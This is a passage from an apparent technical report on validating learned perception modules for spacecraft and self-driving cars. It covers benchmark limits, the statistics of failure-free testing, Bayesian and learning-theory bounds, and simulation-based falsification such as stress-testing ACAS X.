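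*Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (Hicsonmez, Shabayek and colleagues, 2025) used a split of the same sizes for the simpler task of drawing a box around the satellite. On the lightbox images, 250 labelled examples raised a small detector's average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well its boxes fit, from 26 to 83. A larger detector did better when trained on the laboratory images alone than when the renderings were added.

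Both studies report what they did, and their question is practical, since an agency could well photograph a model before launch and want to know how many pictures it needs. But the result no longer measures the gap that SPEED+ was built to expose, because the training and test images share a room, a lamp, a camera and a model. They also share tracking markers and mounting holes, which Park and colleagues had to leave visible and which the renderings lack. A network trained on laboratory images could use these features as landmarks, but the real satellite would not have the markers.

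The new scores also don't belong on the old leaderboard, because the test set is smaller, the training labels are different, and Singh and colleagues gave their network the true box around the satellite instead of making it find one. A reader who sees only "tested on SPEED+" would not know about these differences. A team that cites a public score should state which images were used for training, used for adaptation, and held out for testing.

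### SHIRT: the same satellite in motion

SPEED+ images have unrelated, random poses, so they can't show whether errors persist from one moment to the next. SHIRT has two continuous sequences of the same model satellite. In one, the camera craft holds its distance. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) describes the other as "a slow approach of a chaser towards a tumbling spacecraft".

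Continuity makes the task easier in one respect, because a filter can combine each new image with a prediction from the satellite's earlier motion. On the holding sequence, SPNv2's orientation error averaged about 17 degrees when it processed each image separately. Hadfield and colleagues report an error of 7.2 degrees for DOPER image by image and less than one degree with a filter. The filter reduced the position error less, from 17.8 to 12.9 centimetres. Smoothing, which also uses later images, reduced the orientation error to 0.6 degrees, but those images aren't available to a spacecraft in flight.

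DOPER had already adapted to SPEED+ lightbox images from the same laboratory, so SHIRT did not test it in a new setting. SHIRT also has only two trajectories, which is very few however many images each contains. Because the sequences are recorded, a bad estimate cannot steer the camera into a worse position, as it could in orbit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* that most benchmarks for space robots test single components, and that none yet covers the complete loop from perception to recovery from failure.

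### SegmentMeIfYouCan: objects nobody trained for

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a method can mark objects in a road scene as unknown if they fit none of the network's classes. A road-scene network usually assigns every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes. If a sleigh is lying in the road and the list has no class for sleighs, the network has to assign it to another class, and may do so with high confidence.

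The benchmark has two parts. The anomaly part contains 100 images from the web, showing 26 types of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, that fall outside the 19 classes in the Cityscapes data set of street scenes. The obstacle part is more relevant to driving and contains 327 images of the road ahead with 31 types of object on it, including stuffed toys and tree stumps. On average, the obstacles fill about a thousandth of the image. At least three people reviewed each labelled image. Anyone can download the images, but the organisers keep the labels private and use their own server to score predictions.

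Pixel scores reward a method for ranking unknown pixels above ordinary ones, and 100 is perfect. Large objects dominate them. Chan and colleagues therefore also count whole objects, and the table uses their most lenient threshold, under which a method finds an obstacle if its prediction overlaps it by more than a quarter. These are some of the 2021 results for obstacles:

| Method | Pixel score | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False objects |
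|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 255 | 1,494 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 79 | 580 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 133 | 352 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.1 | 136 | 151 |

Maximum softmax flags pixels where an ordinary network has low confidence, and it misses two out of three obstacles. Road inpainting erases a patch of road, fills it in from the surroundings and flags whatever differs from the original image. Maximized entropy retrains the network to give low-confidence predictions for objects outside its usual classes.

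Maximized entropy is far ahead of road inpainting on pixel score and produces about a quarter as many false objects, but it misses 72% more obstacles. The leaderboard does not show which method is safer, because it does not weigh missed obstacles against needless stops. Even maximized entropy's 151 false objects are a lot, at nearly one for every two images. With a camera taking ten images a second, that would be more than four false objects a second unless a confirmation rule removed most of them.

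When maximized entropy is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags only 0.8% of clear road pixels. But the benchmark has over 300 times as many road pixels as obstacle pixels, so wrongly flagged pixels would still outnumber correctly flagged ones by nearly three to one.

The standard scoring procedure also uses information that a car would not have. By default, it chooses the threshold for flagging a pixel that best balances precision and recall, which requires the ground-truth labels, and it ignores predicted objects smaller than a limit based on the smallest real ones. Entrants may submit their own masks instead. An acceptance test should fix the threshold and size limit before anyone runs it.

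Scores have risen since 2021, and later methods have passed 90 on the pixel measure in both parts, but still no method leads on every measure. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) introduced ContMAV, which at the time ranked first on three of the five anomaly measures, fourth on the main pixel measure and sixth on object overlap.

These data sets still cover bad weather poorly. Chan and colleagues collected another 85 images at night and in extreme conditions such as snowstorms, but left them out of the published results because the images differed so much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy to fill this gap. It has varied weather, harder driving scenes and a wider range of objects.

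### Why a public score rarely suffices

Chan and colleagues warn that people might mistake their benchmark for a safety guarantee, and write that "it cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". The other data sets in this section cannot certify this either.

Every SPEED+ laboratory image comes from one camera and lens, and every nuScenes scene was recorded with the same arrangement of sensors, so a manufacturer with different hardware needs its own images. The data sets also rarely match a module's operational design domain (ODD). For example, nuScenes has no snowy winter scenes. SPEED+ images show the satellite from within about 10 metres, so a pose score on them is not evidence that a module can find a satellite at 100 metres.

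Most of the metrics, like ImageNet accuracy, don't measure harm, and averaging can rank the more dangerous module higher. Suppose one pose estimator is slightly wrong in every SPEED+ image and scores 0.07. Another is perfect in 97% of images and reports a random orientation in the rest, where its average error is about 2.2. The second scores 0.066 and ranks higher, although it might ram the satellite. Counting large failures separately reveals this problem. Hadfield and colleagues did this and found that adaptation cut DOPER's gross failures from 461 to 14 on the lightbox images. NAVSIM comes closer to weighting errors by harm, since a collision reduces the score for that moment to zero, but it doesn't distinguish a collision that scrapes a bumper from one that kills a pedestrian.

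Public data sets are also much too short to measure the rates of rare events. All of nuScenes contains less than six hours of driving, or about 170 kilometres at 30 km/h. At the rate assumed in the earlier risk budget, the car would have to brake for someone on a crossing around 17 times in that distance, but the budget allowed only one miss in 100,000 such occasions. Waymo's end-to-end set has many more unusual situations, but it can't provide a failure rate either, because Waymo selected them.

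Finally, a module's training data may overlap with the test data. Large vision models learn from images collected across the web, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan team found its anomalies there too. Hiding the labels prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still have been trained on images of the same objects. The benchmark also lets entrants train on other data sets with objects outside the Cityscapes classes, so a method may be trained on images of cows and then get credit for finding an "unknown" cow in the test. Teams can also learn a little about the hidden answers from each leaderboard score, and one team in the SPEED+ competition made 68 submissions.

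Some kinds of learned module have hardly any public data. The National Academies want benchmarks for five kinds: modules trained on labelled examples, novelty detectors, detectors that flag when a system has left its operating conditions, modules that learn by trial and error, and models of the user. Most of the data sets in this section test the first kind.

### What public sets are good for

Despite these limits, public data sets let a safety team compare modules under equal conditions, which private tests almost never do. In the first SPEED+ experiments, HigherHRNet, which marks likely positions for each of the satellite's corners, lost less accuracy on laboratory images than networks that output coordinates or an orientation directly. A mission team could use that result to choose a design before spending anything on its own tests.

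Outsiders can also inspect public data sets, which is how they found the missing labels in KITTI and the repeated streets in nuScenes. A manufacturer's private test set may have the same faults, but nobody outside the company can look for them. A regulator could reasonably ask for a score on a public set as well as the private one, to check that the applicant's test is not unusually easy.

The plainest argument for using public data sets is cost. Few companies could build a room with two robot arms and calibrated artificial sunlight, but anyone can download SPEED+, which Stanford recorded in one. Its licence excludes commercial use, so a company may need permission first.

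Public data sets are probably most useful early in a project, for choosing between methods, rehearsing the test software and discarding weak candidates. A pedestrian detector that fails badly on ACDC's fog images should not go into a car meant to drive in fog, unless its developers can show that the camera or the labels caused the failure. A detector that does well on those images can go on to the team's own independent test.

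## How much testing a safety claim needs

The size of an independent test depends on the failure rate that the team has to rule out. Suppose a module fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is 5% or less, a module that bad would very likely have failed at least once, so a clean test is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below $p$. The test therefore needs

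$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

trials. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, $n$ is 2,995, or about 3,000. The detector in the earlier risk budget may miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, which takes about 300,000 encounters, or 3 million km of driving at one encounter per 10 km. One failure per billion hours, roughly what aviation allows for catastrophic failures, takes about 3 billion hours. That is 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

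The 95% means that a module exactly at the limit passes one time in twenty, not that a module that passes has a 95% chance of being good. A developer who submits twenty modules at the limit should expect one to pass.

### When some trials fail

A real module will probably fail now and then during a long test. If it fails $k$ times in $n$ trials, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method finds the upper limit on its failure rate by solving this equation for $p$:

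$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

One failure in 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.158% on the failure rate, so the test no longer shows that the rate is below 0.1%. The table shows how long the test must be to allow for failures and still show a rate below 0.1%. The last column gives the chance that a good module, with a true rate of 0.05%, passes.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good module passes |
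|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

The shortest test is therefore a poor choice for a developer, since it has more than a 75% chance of rejecting a module twice as good as required. The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it begins with 3,000 trials and moves down a row after each failure, a bad module gets several chances to pass and the confidence is no longer 95%.

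### Why nobody can test to one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't establish this kind of reliability for software. Both arguments rest on counting failures, so they apply equally to learned modules.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail in one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

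Extrapolating from debugging data doesn't remove the need for impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

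Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that gets one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second. A flight controller already gets ten inputs every second, so testing it at that rate would save no time. A computer can process recorded images much faster than a car collects them, but this saves little time for a pedestrian detector, because the slow part is finding and labelling 300,000 separate encounters.

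Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, so redundancy is an unreliable shortcut around testing. Suppose three such programs vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about three times in a trillion executions, or about once in 100 million hours at one execution per second. Without independence, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which joint errors were far more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

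Testing could easily miss this dependence. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

The earlier risk budget is open to the same objection. It allows detector misses to cause one collision per billion km, which would take 3 billion km to demonstrate directly. Testing the detector alone takes only 3 million km, because the budget assumes that the backup brake fails in 1% of the detector's misses and that 10% of those failures end in a collision. The team has to demonstrate those figures too. Showing that the backup fails in fewer than 1% of misses takes about 300 misses without a backup failure, and a detector that only just meets its target would need 300 million km to produce them. The team could provoke misses on purpose, but then it would have to show that the backup works as well in natural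 ones.

Littlewood and Strigini think the extreme targets are meaningful, but they object that an engineer who met one would not know it. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a single such failure in 30 years, which seems a reasonable goal. They suggest designing systems so that no single piece of software needs to be that reliable, and mention guidelines for British nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A team can test that figure with 30,000 failure-free demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

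### How many miles a self-driving car needs

For driverless cars, the benchmark people care about most is the human driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. They used US rates for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

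| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate equal to the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is the formula for failure-free trials again, with a mile as the trial. The bottom row comes from

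$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $H$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the car's true rate. The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of proving it. As the difference between the two rates shrinks, the mileage rises steeply, and for a 5% improvement in deaths it reaches 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion.

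These figures depend on debatable choices. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut 275 million miles to 64 million. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

Fleets have since driven much further than anyone could in 2016, but with paying passengers on board. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

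| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to show, for all three outcomes, that they crash less than human drivers in the places where they operate. Chance can't plausibly explain even the difference in the last row, where the count is three. The exact 95% interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and 8.8 crashes would still be 85% fewer than expected if the human figure is right. The human figure is an estimate and may be too low, because Waymo did not raise it to allow for serious crashes missing from police records.

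An outside study supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's comparison doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total through March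 as just over 220 million miles, about 50 million less than in June. At that pace, Waymo could reach 578 million miles in about a year and a half. However, all of these distances would change if the correct human rate for city streets differs from the national average, as it may.

The results for rarer kinds of crash are also uncertain. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence about rural roads or unmapped towns.

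All these rates describe the whole car. A pedestrian detector could miss people fairly often while other sensors and cautious driving kept the crash rate low, so a manufacturer that put the same detector into another car could not assume the same crash rate.

### Correlated images

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 300,000 images in just over eight hours, but these amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent trials because errors in successive images of the same person are correlated.

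Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give equally precise results. For $n$ images in groups of $m$, one group per encounter, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results within an encounter are. It is 0 if the images are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose a team has 1,000 encounters with 100 images each and the detector makes no errors:

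| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,200 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 | 1 in 660 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |

A team that ignored a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 would claim a limit 50 times too low. A faster camera hardly helps, because doubling the number of images per encounter raises the effective sample size only from 1,980 to 1,990. A test without failures also gives no information about $\rho$, so it is safest to count each encounter as one trial.

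Encounters can also be correlated if they share a street, a day or a person. SMIRK's independent test set shows only three people, so the sample size for estimating how often SMIRK will do badly with somebody new is three. It did badly with one of them, the road worker. Even if the team had picked the three at random, the exact 95% interval for the share of people with whom SMIRK does badly would run from 1% to 91%.

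### Test conditions unlike real use

The formula also holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real encounters happen in fog, where a detector misses 30% of pedestrians. Those misses alone give it an overall miss rate of 0.3%, three times a limit of one in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would include about 30 in fog, with around nine misses, but a sample collected in a dry month could include no fog at all.

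More trials in the dry month would not help, and there is no general way to convert one result into the other. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to predict reliability in a new environment from tests in the old one.

If the team knows the real frequencies, it can reweight the results, but reweighting can lose a lot of precision. If the miss rate were the same in every slice of the balanced test set described earlier, its 4,000 reweighted encounters would measure the overall rate about as precisely as 1,860 random ones.

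### Rare and severe cases

A team may want a separate limit for each slice. If 1% of encounters involve children at night, random driving has to cover 300,000 encounters to include 3,000 of that kind. Searching for these encounters or staging them is much quicker.

Testing more slices makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. The full grid for the crossing had 81 combinations of conditions. If the module's failure rate were exactly at the limit in all of them, about four would pass by luck at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of even one lucky pass below 5%, the team needs about 7,400 failure-free trials per combination instead of 3,000, which brings the total to nearly 600,000.

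The shortage is worse for the most severe outcomes, which are usually the rarest. Waymo's record includes 61 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. A team could use minor crashes to predict severe ones, but the ratio between the two may differ for human and automated drivers. Waymo's ratio is over three times the human ratio in the same comparison.

### Counting evidence from before the test

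All the calculations so far treat the module as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Bayesian statistics lets engineers include what they knew. They describe their initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. With the prior that Littlewood and Strigini use, the chance that a system which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ is

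$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the prior. If $a=1$ and $b=0$, which represents near-total ignorance, a system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. On this reasoning, an even chance of a billion hours without failure takes a billion hours of clean testing.

If $a$ is still 1 but $b$ is larger, the prior has the same effect as $b$ extra hours of failure-free testing. Suppose the team needs an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000. It could set $b$ to a million, but the claim would then rest almost entirely on the prior, which already gives even odds of a million hours before the test raises the figure to 1,001,000.

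The prior therefore needs evidence of its own. A good record with earlier products could provide some, but less than people might expect. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will be sufficiently reliable. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure this resemblance. Simulated driving could supply a prior too, if the simulator is realistic enough.

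Engineers can sometimes assign a probability to a small conventional program having no faults, which gives them a stronger prior. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can do this for a neural network, because its failures are too easy to find.

Bayesian methods seem most useful for modest targets. If an earlier version handled 200,000 relevant encounters without a miss, and the team can defend counting them, the new version might need only 100,000 more without a miss to support a limit of one in 100,000. These methods help least when the target is one failure in a billion hours, because no realistic amount of prior evidence would be nearly enough to support it.

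### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) describes a method that keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. Each result updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, 0.8 of the result counts towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. The method then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

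They tested it on a current object detector, YOLOv12, with images from BDD100K, a public driving data set. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

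The pooled figure looks very precise because it comes from 24,650 people, but it does not show that performance collapses in fog. Combining the separate estimates gives the same overall value, 0.653, but with 21 times as much uncertainty by the method's own measure, because it accounts for poorly tested situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues say that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing, but the result arguably already shows that detection is worse in those conditions. The exact 95% interval for five detections out of 22 runs from 8% to 45%, so even its upper end is far below the pooled figure. The interval assumes 22 independent trials, so the evidence is weaker if several of the people stood together in the same picture.

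The small sample also gives the prior more influence. Switching the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moves the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 but barely changes the clear-day estimate. For trucks on foggy nights, the method estimates a detection chance of 0.333 from a single case, which was a miss. That estimate is a sensible way to express ignorance, but it would be a mistake to use it as a measured rate. For acceptance, a team should compare the pessimistic end of each estimate with its limit.

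CUBICS shows which situations need more testing, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed. Each situation still takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate, and the number of situations multiplies with every condition added. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that failures can cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Their method weights old and new results equally, so it responds slowly if performance drifts, and it can't account for situations that nobody listed.

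### Bounds from learning theory

In learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the examples already checked. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a classifier's expected error in real use is the same quantity as IEC 61508's "probability of failure on demand", so a tight bound would provide what a safety case needs.

A simple bound for independent test data comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate $p$ satisfies

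$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the failure rate in the test. For 100,000 independent trials without a failure, the bound is 0.39%. The exact binomial limit for the same result is 0.003%, about 130 times lower. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold whatever the true failure rate is, which makes it very loose when failures are rare. It would take 15 billion trials to reach one in 100,000, compared with 300,000 by the exact method.

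Bounds based on the training data are more ambitious, because they would save the cost of a separate test. But the training algorithm picked the network for doing well on those data, so the bound has to cover every network it could have picked. For a network with a million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, there are $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities, and the simplest bound adds their logarithm:

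$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{32{,}000{,}000\,\ln 2+\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With a million independent training images, the square root is 3.33. The bound therefore limits the network's failure rate to at most 333%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Reducing that term to 1% would take about 111 billion images, and many detectors have far more than a million weights, so they would need even more. More refined bounds can be much tighter, but Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees were missing. A team that needs to estimate the generalisation gap for EASA would do better to use an independent test set and the exact binomial limit.

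Bensalem and colleagues propose bounding the failure rate of a network together with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups known inputs into "boxes" according to the network's internal response to them, and accepts the network's decision on a new input only if that input falls into a box where earlier decisions were correct. Each box gets its own bound. The monitor can make the accepted decisions safer by rejecting more of them, but a monitor that rejects everything is useless. Each bound also still requires many samples. A box with 1,000 fresh, independent samples and no errors supports a bound of about 0.3% for inputs that fall into it. A bound of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 such samples in that box alone, also without errors.

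## When simulation can stand in for physical testing

Showing that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters would take about 3 million km of driving, and nobody can ethically stage a test in which a real child runs in front of the car. A computer can simulate thousands of such encounters overnight. The results are evidence about the real system only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the detector fail.

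### Four kinds of simulation

Engineers use the word "simulation" for several kinds of test, which suit different objectives:

| Kind | What is real | Objectives it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged data | Recorded sensor data | Missed pedestrians, position errors | The recording cannot respond to the module |
| Synthetic sensor images | The module | The same, in rare or dangerous scenes | Drawn images differ from real ones |
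| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software | Collisions, impact speed, needless stops | Everything outside the software is a model |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some equipment | Response time, behaviour of the on-board computer | The surroundings are still a model |

Replay feeds old recordings to a new version of the module. Suppose the car that made a recording braked for a pedestrian, and the new version would have detected that pedestrian a second later. The rest of the recording still shows the view from a car that braked in time, so replay cannot show whether a car using the new version would have hit anyone.

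Synthetic images come with exact labels, but a module that does well on them can still do badly on real photographs. Networks trained on renderings had this problem with the SPEED+ satellite images.

In a closed-loop simulation, the module's outputs affect its later inputs. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the simulated car brakes, and the next image shows the view from a slower car. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect this kind of simulation to real equipment, such as the car's computer or brakes. Engineers can also drive a real car around an empty track while its software receives data about simulated traffic.

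One system may need several kinds of test. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a car that parks itself at up to about 10 km/h. Its detector must locate nearby pedestrians correctly, and this is tested on synthetic camera images. The car must also brake at 7 m/s² or harder when a pedestrian is too close, which requires a closed-loop test. Another requirement limits the time for one cycle of sensing, planning and acting. This can't be tested on an office computer because the cycle time depends on the computer in the car.

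### Searching for a violation

Random simulated driving seldom produces an accident, for the same reason that real driving seldom does. Falsification instead uses a directed search to find a scenario that violates an objective. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works.

The engineers first write the objective as a formula, often in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. In aviation, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The objective of never having one is

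$$\Box\,\neg(d_h<500\ \wedge\ d_v<100)$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Another symbol, $\Diamond$, means "eventually" and can express mission goals. For instance, $\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}}<10)$ requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its destination at some point in the next 100 seconds, so a distant vehicle that never moves would violate it.

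The next step is to calculate how close each simulated run comes to a violation. This number is called robustness, and for the collision formula it is

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\bigl(d_h(t)-500,\ d_v(t)-100\bigr)$$

Suppose at one moment the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically. The horizontal margin is −50 feet and the vertical margin is 30 feet. One positive margin is enough for safety, so the score for that moment is the larger margin, 30. If the vertical distance had been 90 feet, the score would have been −10, which is a violation. The robustness of the run is its lowest score at any moment.

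Finally, an optimiser adjusts whatever the engineers allow it to change, such as when a pilot starts to climb. It simulates a run, calculates the robustness, and tries new values that seem likely to reduce the robustness. A run with a robustness of 30 is a more promising starting point than one with 3,000, although a pass/fail test would not distinguish them. The search succeeds when it finds a run with a robustness below zero, which is a counterexample.

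The measure can misdirect the search because, as Corso and colleagues warn, quantities with large values can dominate it. A foot of horizontal distance is also not equivalent to a foot of vertical distance. An airliner at 250 knots covers 500 feet in a little over a second, but takes 20 seconds to climb 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. Engineers may therefore have to rescale the quantities. If the search finds no violation, there may be none, or the optimiser may have missed it.

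### Stress-testing a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X looks up its advice in tables that a computer optimised in advance, rather than using a neural network. The search described here would work the same way on a network because it doesn't use the system's internal workings.

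*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X by searching for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision. Likelihood matters because a search that ignores it can almost always produce a collision by having one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, which teaches an engineer little.

Their simulator advances one second at a time. At each step, the search chooses the random number that determines what the pilots do. A run scores higher if the pilots' manoeuvres are likely according to a statistical model built from radar records of US air traffic. It gets a bonus if it ends in a near mid-air collision, and otherwise loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, returns to early choices that have led to high scores but keeps trying new ones.

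Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

The individual cases were more useful than the counts. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so the pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and none manoeuvred out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this problem and were working on it.

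The accuracy of the ranking by likelihood depends on the accuracy of the pilot model. Some of the failures involved a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots get an early traffic alert that the simulator left out. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by noise.

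### Finding failures is not measuring their rate

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search tries thousands of variations of each encounter and keeps the worst. Lee and colleagues cite a separate evaluation of a later ACAS X version on almost 6 million encounters from the same traffic model, where the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 0.017% per encounter. That is roughly a thousand times lower than 18%, and most of the difference comes from the search.

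A better search algorithm would raise the 18% without making any aircraft less safe. A count such as "12 failures found" therefore depends as much on the team's search as on its module. To estimate a failure rate, the team needs to know how likely each simulated run is in real use.

Importance sampling makes that possible while still concentrating on dangerous situations. The tester makes them more common than they are in reality, then gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate:

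$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x_i),\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $\mathbf{1}_A(x_i)$ is 1 if run $x_i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $P(x)$ is the probability of run $x$ in real traffic, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test.

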